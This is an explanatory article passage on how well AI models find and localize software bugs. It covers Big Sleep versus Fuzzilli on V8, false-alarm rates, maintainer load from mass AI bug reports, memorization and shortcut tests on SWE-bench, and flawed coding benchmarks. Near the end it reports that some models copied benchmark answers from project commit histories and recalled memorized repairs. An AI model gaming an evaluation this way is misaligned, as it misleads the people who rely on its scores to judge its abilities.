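Google similarly uses a model to check V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An agent called Big Sleep reviews new commits once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, runs continuously and usually starts testing a change within hours. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared the two tools' bug reports from April to September 2026.

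| Reports about V8 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All | 441 | 316 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

The lead switches twice between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli, depending on which reports are counted. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned faulty configuration, such as a mechanism that didn't properly block unsafe settings. These were real bugs but had little effect on security. Many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates. Google's system groups crashes by stack trace, so one fault that crashes V8 in two slightly different ways can produce two reports.

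Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and at least one fix referred to it. By this measure, Big Sleep did only slightly better than the other system. The comparison leaves out cost, because Google hasn't tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible.

The reports overlapped on only 25% of specific bugs. This method tends to underestimate overlap, probably because developers may fix a bug that one system reports before the other can find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated an overlap of about 60%. Even a 60% overlap leaves many bugs that only one of the approaches could find, and Groß recommends using both.

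Fuzzing did much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, where it found one of 21 bugs. Faults in V8 often cause crashes, which a fuzzer can recognize, whereas Anthropic selected logic bugs, which seldom cause the failures that automated tools detect. Fuzzilli is also a specialized tool that has been developed for years.

The 45 vulnerabilities Big Sleep found also don't measure how well a model searches an entire codebase. Its daily task starts from the latest changes, so the harness has already narrowed down where to look. Such a review might never catch a fault that arises when one old module passes an unexpected value to another.

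### False alarms

When a bug report describes a real failure, at least one fault exists. A search through code with no reported bugs has no such guarantee, and even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a repository has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty. A model that recognizes nine of the faulty functions and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones would produce nine real findings and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its reports would be right.

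Testing each suspicion can remove most of the false alarms. If testing eliminated 95 false alarms and one real bug, eight of the remaining 13 reports would be right, or 62%. But a test can't help when it relies on the same mistaken rule as the report. The agent's Easter test, for example, ran correctly and still led to a false alarm.

Checking the remaining reports takes time. Before filing more of their agent's findings, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review the most serious ones, at an average of one hour per bug. They discarded any bug that one of the experts was unsure about, then checked the rest themselves. At an hour per report, finding one worth sending takes about three hours if 32% of reports are worth sending, and about an hour and a quarter at the 81% reached by the top-ranked reports.

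A valid report may still concern a minor problem. Anthropic sent 112 reports about the Firefox browser to its developer, Mozilla, over two weeks in early 2026. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), 22 led to official vulnerability listings, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Roughly 90 reports did not concern security. They could still be real bugs, but a security team would have had to read them to find the 22.

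Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, and the Linux kernel's maintainers have seen the quality of such reports improve (Michigan Public, 2026). Better reports each waste less of a maintainer's time, but they are also harder to dismiss at a glance.

### Duplicate reports and the load on maintainers

Finding bugs has become faster than checking and repairing them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to an early model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to examine more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged over 23,000 possible bugs. Outside security firms had confirmed 1,726 of them when Hackread's *Claude Mythos AI Identified 10,000+ Software Vulnerabilities in One Month* appeared. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that no human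 had looked at most of the findings, so the unconfirmed ones weren't necessarily false alarms.

By then, Anthropic had sent maintainers 530 bugs it considered high or critical in severity, and the maintainers had repaired 75 (14%). A repair took about two weeks on average, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, and some maintainers asked for reports to come more slowly. The count came early in the project, so some of the unrepaired bugs had only recently been reported. But Anthropic has also held back bugs it has confirmed, because its staff and partners lack the time to handle them.

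Large companies have the same problem. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes an internal Microsoft meeting about SharePoint, the company's collaboration software. Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April 2026 alone. A manager said the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could fix them.

Duplicates add to the work. Of the 316 extra bugs from Anthropic's experiment, 60% were already known or fixed, partly because the models were reading old versions of the code. The Rust project already had around 178 similar safety problems open when Claude's findings began to arrive. Nicholas Carlini, one of the experiment's researchers, asked experienced Rust developers to verify the compiler bug before filing it, and is holding back other candidates until someone has checked them.

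Separate teams can also find the same bug at about the same time. In November 2026, Anthropic announced an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware (the built-in software that starts a machine). MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that Google had found it too. A fix now exists, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that it could take months to reach servers already in use.

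## Whether a high localization score means a useful diagnosis

A localization score measures how often a model names the code that developers changed. A model can sometimes do this without diagnosing the bug if it remembers the project or matches words in the bug report to a file name. It can also name the right file but explain the failure wrongly. Researchers have tested how much of the score comes from these shortcuts, and whether better localization leads to more repairs.

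### How much models remember

Tamoyan and colleagues measured how well a model can locate bugs in code it can't see. They started with their complete search harness, SHERLOC, then removed one source of information after another and ran Qwen3-235B on SWE-bench Verified each time.

| What the model received | Recall@1 for files |
|---|---|
| Bug report, list of files and search tools | 81.3% |
| Bug report and list of files | 68.3% |
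| Bug report only | 64.9% |
| Bug report with file paths hidden | 57.9% |

In the last setting, the model had to write out the file path without being able to open the repository, and it still got more than half of the bugs right. In a separate run, the researchers hid the paths in the bug reports but left the model its tools and the list of files. Recall was 80.0%, so the paths in the reports mattered little once the model could search.

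The researchers also examined 50 of the correct answers that the model gave from the text alone. Some bug reports mentioned well-known functions, and others quoted an error message that only one module produces. A programmer who knows Django well could name some of these files too. Tamoyan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the 57.9% to familiarity with popular libraries rather than memory of individual tasks.

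In a similar run, recall varied by project, from 85% for the 32 scikit-learn bugs to 64% for the 231 from Django, 49% for the 44 from Sphinx and 33% for the ten from pylint. A project's fame doesn't explain all of the differences, since matplotlib is one of the best-known Python libraries and its recall was only 55%.

Tamoyan and colleagues attribute the 22-point gap between 57.9% and 80.0% to exploring the repository. That gap doesn't predict how the system would do on a private project like the online shop. The model couldn't rely on memory there, but its tools might find many of the files it would otherwise have remembered. Recall would probably be below 80%, but it could stay well above 22%.

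Some models also remember particular repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. Each of the three reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the task for some bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that developers had changed to fix an Astropy bug and quoted, word for word, a comment from the deleted code. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a Django task and wrote out the corrected rule for valid usernames, with its line numbers. OpenAI gives examples but no overall rate.

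A model that remembers a repair can locate the bug without diagnosing it, and hiding file paths won't stop it from recognizing the report. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more precise test. Experts split each bug report into pieces, which the model receives one at a time, from vaguest to most specific, without access to the code. The researchers record how much it recalls, which may be nothing useful, the affected files or functions, the idea behind the repair, or the patch itself.

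### Changes that should make no difference

Another test is to alter a program without changing what it does. A model that found a fault by working out the program's behaviour should still find it after the change. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, using 1,307 Python and Java programs, each in a single file with a description of its purpose. They inserted one-line faults, such as a loop with the wrong number of steps or a minus sign in place of a plus, and prompted ten models to identify the faulty line.

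The table gives the accuracy of six of the ten models before any further changes. Each range covers four kinds of faults. The figures leave out faults that none of the ten models found, so accuracy across all faults would be somewhat lower.

| Model | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32–59% | 32–83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33–45% | 11–71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28–35% | 17–31% |
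| GPT-4o | 20–33% | 17–28% |
| QwQ, 32 billion parameters | 14–17% | 4–19% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9–16% | 6–11% |

Whenever a model found a fault, the researchers altered the program and gave it to the same model again. In 78% of these cases, the model missed the fault it had found before. The models still found 29.0% of the faults after the researchers gave variables misleading names, 25.6% after they added misleading comments, and 20.4% after they added code that never runs. Changing the order of functions in the Java programs reduced accuracy by 83%.

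One program places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified its bug, a loop that stopped one row too early. Haroon and colleagues then renamed a function and a variable and added a comment that one of the functions counts the queens. After these changes, Claude instead identified the bug as a line that adds a result to a list.

The 78% probably overstates how much the models relied on superficial features. A model that finds a fault by luck may miss it on a second try even if the code hasn't changed. A false comment could mislead a careful programmer too. Adding code or reordering functions also moves the faulty line, so a model that recognizes the fault but miscounts lines gets no credit. Renaming variables, which doesn't change the line numbers, did the least harm.

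Miscounting might also help explain why models located far more faults early in the code than late. Haroon and colleagues placed faults at random throughout the programs, but 56% of the faults that models located were in the first quarter of the code and only 6% were in the last quarter.

Haroon and colleagues also found that newer versions of Claude and Gemini had improved by only one or two percentage points. The 2026 models that Daxerer and colleagues tested did far better, finding nearly all the faults in rewritten programs without running any code. But most of those programs were under 25 lines long, while the ones Haroon and colleagues used averaged 250.

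### File names as clues

In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) replaced each file path with a meaningless label but left the code unchanged. For example, `config/loader.py` might become `d_f4e8/m_008e.py`. The table shows how many of 193 SWE-bench Lite bugs each system located, counting only the first file it named.

| System | Real paths | Meaningless paths |
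|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with search tools | 188 | 188 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search tools | 142 | 92 |
| Moatless with GPT-4o | 143 | 131 |
| Agentless with GPT-4o | 135 | 0 |

Agentless's performance fell sharply because it chooses files by name before reading their code. Moatless searches the code itself, and its performance fell only slightly. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell by at least 13 points, even under the most favourable assumptions about the runs that ended without an answer because of request limits or technical errors.

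GPT-6.1 Sol evidently didn't depend on the file paths, but the result doesn't rule out memorization. The code kept its original function names and import statements, so the model may still have recognized the projects.

Chen and colleagues also showed that two models can have nearly the same score for different reasons. They trained two versions of a Qwen model to rank files, one using the path and the first 50 lines of each file, the other using only the path. With real paths, recall@1 was 57.0% for the version that saw code and 55.7% for the path-only version. With meaningless paths, it was 39.7% and 0.3%.

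Even a model that sees code may rely more on a file's path than on its contents. In another test, the researchers swapped the paths of the correct file and one other file for bugs that a similar model had located correctly. The model then ranked the wrong file first in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on how they chose the other file.

Real projects rarely have names this misleading. Across 862 bugs whose correct file had once had a different name, showing the model the oldest name lowered recall@1 by only 3.5 points. File names are also legitimate evidence, since programmers choose them to describe what a file does. But a system that depends on them could do much worse on a project full of files called `utils.py` than its benchmark score suggests.

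### From the right file to the right lines

A file can contain dozens of functions, so finding the right file may leave much of the search undone. Chen and colleagues used four Qwen2.5 models to rank files for 1,113 bugs from GREPO, another collection of bugs in Python projects. A second model then chose a function from the ten highest-ranked files. When the first file was correct, only 45.0% of the first-choice functions were ones the developers had changed.

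In more than nine out of ten misses, a correct function was among the candidates, so the usual problem was that the model chose the wrong one. It saw the functions' names and a short summary of each file, but not the functions' code. The result depended heavily on this setup. When a general-purpose Qwen model made the choice, the rate was about 27%, and it fell below 9% when codes such as `fn_0000` replaced the names. A stronger model that compared all the candidates at once did about 36 points better than the general-purpose one. Models can therefore do better than 45.0%, but that result still shows that a file score can't replace a function score.

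The exact lines also matter for repair. SHERLOC named exactly the right files for 371 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but its line ranges fully covered the developers' changes in only 144 of them. Tamoyan and colleagues gave SHERLOC's answers to repair agents built from five models and two harnesses. The agents resolved 82.5% of the tasks with full coverage and 59.9% of the other 227. The gap was at least 18 points in every combination of model and harness.

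This doesn't prove that missing lines caused the extra failures. The 144 tasks may have been easier, since a small, simple change is easier both to cover completely and to write. The agents could also search for missing lines themselves, which is probably why they still resolved well over half of the other tasks.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger difference when the repair model could see and edit only one function. Under this restriction, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 23 of 90 attempts with a correct function and one of 176 with an incorrect one. In a separate set of runs, a model received the whole file and could choose where to edit. It succeeded in 18 of 67 attempts when the system had identified the right function and 15 of 117 when it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. That gap shrank from 14 percentage points to three after the researchers corrected an error in the function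 rankings.

Perfect localization doesn't guarantee a repair. Sepidband and colleagues examined 209 SWE-bench Verified bugs that their system, RGFL, had failed to repair. RGFL identified the wrong file in 28 cases, the wrong function or class in 111, and the wrong lines in 175, and many bugs fell into more than one of these groups. In 21 cases, every location was right and the patch still failed.

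They then supplied the correct locations and ran the repair step again. Supplying the correct files repaired 14 of the 28 bugs. Adding the correct functions and classes repaired 29 of the 111, and adding the correct lines repaired 33 of the 175. Most of the 209 bugs remained unrepaired.

More precise information sometimes made the repair worse. The researchers gave the model only the correct file for 70 bugs it had failed to repair even with the correct functions, and it repaired nine. One of the nine required a new method in a Django file. With the whole file, the model copied the pattern of similar methods and included the necessary `alias` parameter. When the prompt emphasized particular functions, the model left the parameter out. Some of the nine repairs may have succeeded only because the model tried again, but the Django case shows why surrounding code can be useful.

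### One bug, several right answers

All of these scores treat the developers' patch as the answer key. Suppose the online shop's developer fixed the invoice by dividing the tax rate by 100 on line 3 of `config/loader.py`. Four models might give these answers:

| Location and explanation | Right file | Right line | Right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `loader.py`, line 3: supplies a percentage, but `add_tax` expects a fraction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
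| `totals.py`, line 3: receives a percentage but treats it as a fraction | No | No | Yes |
| `loader.py`, line 3: `float` rounds the tax rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| `loader.py`, line 2: loads another shop's settings | Yes | No | No |

Under a file-level score, three of these answers would count as correct and the second would count as wrong, even though the second would lead to a working repair of the invoice. Under a line-level score, the answer with the false explanation about rounding would still count as correct.

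Which repair is better depends on the rest of the shop's code. The answer key records the repair the developer chose, but not whether another would have worked just as well.

Grading the explanations can catch some of these problems. Tamoyan and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to score each of SHERLOC's 499 findings from 1 to 5 on its account of the cause, its location and its suggested repair. Of these, 317 averaged at least 4. However, they also gave GPT-5.2 the developers' patch, so it may have given lower scores to findings that described a different but valid repair.

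### What a diagnosis adds to a repair

Tamoyan and colleagues gave SHERLOC's locations and explanations to agents that tried to repair the bugs. The table compares the agents' resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified with and without this help.

| Repair model | SWE-agent alone | With SHERLOC | OpenHands alone | With SHERLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.8% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 53.2% | 44.6% | 53.2% |
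| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.7% | 54.0% | 49.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.0% | 63.0% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

The average gain was 4.4 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 5.95 points is based on the better of two versions in each setting. One of those versions uses only findings that GPT-5.2 had approved after seeing the correct patch, which isn't available when repairing a new bug.

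The three models with the lowest resolve rates improved, while MiniMax-M2.5, the best of the five, did worse with both harnesses. The model that produced the findings may often have been too weak at repairs to help MiniMax, or its advice may have distracted MiniMax from a better search of its own. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Poor findings can cancel out much of the benefit of good ones. In one setting, apparently Qwen3-Coder-480B with OpenHands, the resolve rate for the 317 bugs with high-scoring findings rose from 74.8% to 80.4%, or 18 more repairs. For the 182 bugs with lower-scoring findings, it fell from 38.5% to 31.3%, or 13 fewer. The net gain was only five repairs. The bugs with poor findings were harder to begin with, but that can't explain the fall, because both rates are for the same bugs.

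Irrelevant advice also lowered the resolve rate. When the researchers gave each agent a finding from a different bug, the rate fell in nine of the ten settings. For MiniMax with SWE-agent, it fell from 74.4% to 61.0%. The agents could have discovered from the code that the advice was wrong, but evidently they didn't always do so.

A repair system therefore needs a way to reject bad findings without seeing the correct patch. Tamoyan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare each finding with the results of five more searches for the same bug. It accepted 281 findings, and 79% of them had scored at least 4 when the judge saw the patch. The researchers didn't test whether this filter leads to more repairs, and the extra searches add a lot of computation to each diagnosis.

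Sepidband and colleagues' results also show that a large improvement in localization can lead to a much smaller improvement in repair. RGFL identified exactly the right functions and classes for about 165 more bugs in SWE-bench Verified than Agentless did, but the number repaired rose by only 33, from 258 to 291.

### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of the memorized repairs and faulty tasks. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. It found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 tasks had no problems. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, gives the group's own earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels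 the benchmark "Flawed".

The tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks could reject a valid repair because they required particular details of the developers' code. In one pylint task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a model could write a correct repair with a different function name and fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it referred to a detail from Django's later release notes in its reasoning.

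Faulty tests directly affect resolve rates but not localization scores, which compare the locations a model predicts with those changed in the developers' patch. The patch can also be misleading. In one SymPy example, developers fixed three separate problems in a single change, but the bug report describes only one. A line-level answer key based on that change includes code that the report gives no reason to edit.

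OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

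Some models had also copied answers from the projects' commit histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason. Epoch AI prevents such copying in its SWE-bench Verified runs by deleting all history after the bug report and blocking network access.

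FrontierCode, a newer alternative from the coding company Cognition, grades whether a maintainer would accept a change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. Hidden tests check the patch, and a maintainer's scoring guide covers matters such as side effects and the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A patch that corrected the shop's invoice but left five other modules wrong could lose marks under such a guide even if it passed the tests.

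Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The following month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. FrontierCode grades the finished change and doesn't score localization separately. Localization researchers have continued to use SWE-bench Verified, including for CuraLoc in October 2026. This makes it easier to compare new systems with older ones, but doesn't solve the problem of memorization.

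### Developers working with agents

A person who uses a diagnosis also has to understand it and decide whether to trust it. In an early trial of coding agents in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed 16 developers on 246 tasks in large projects. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), the developers estimated that Cursor made them 20% more productive, but it increased the time they took by 19%. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the agent had limited abilities and that developers worked with it interactively instead of letting it complete tasks alone. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. These figures are a poor guide to the much stronger agents of late 2026.

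*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a later online experiment, compared separate groups and produced 54 websites. People who used agents did better on the initial task but understood their code less well. They were also more successful when they later extended their code without an agent, but this advantage reversed in an analysis that accounted for how well each person had done on the initial task. Participants still preferred working with agents.

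The experiment didn't test debugging, but understanding the code matters there too. Someone who doesn't know which modules use the shop's tax rate can't judge whether an agent should have changed the loader or the pricing module.

Experienced developers' test results can also be a poor guide to how well they understand a solution. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten of them using GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed few and explained it well. The groups that asked the agent for checks most often also spent the least time on their own tests. With only ten participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that relying on the agent's checks caused developers to test less.

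How people divide the work may also matter. *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people changing unfamiliar code, reports mixed results for three participants who delegated writing or debugging to the AI. One started giving instructions almost immediately, with little guidance, and didn't finish the task. Another broke the task into steps, worked through them with 38 prompts, and did very well.

Developers' accounts suggest that checking agents' output is now a large part of the job. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers reported that agents reduced their workload, but 39% said they often received output that was plausible but wrong. Many found it very or extremely demanding to review code they hadn't written (59%) and to deal with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).
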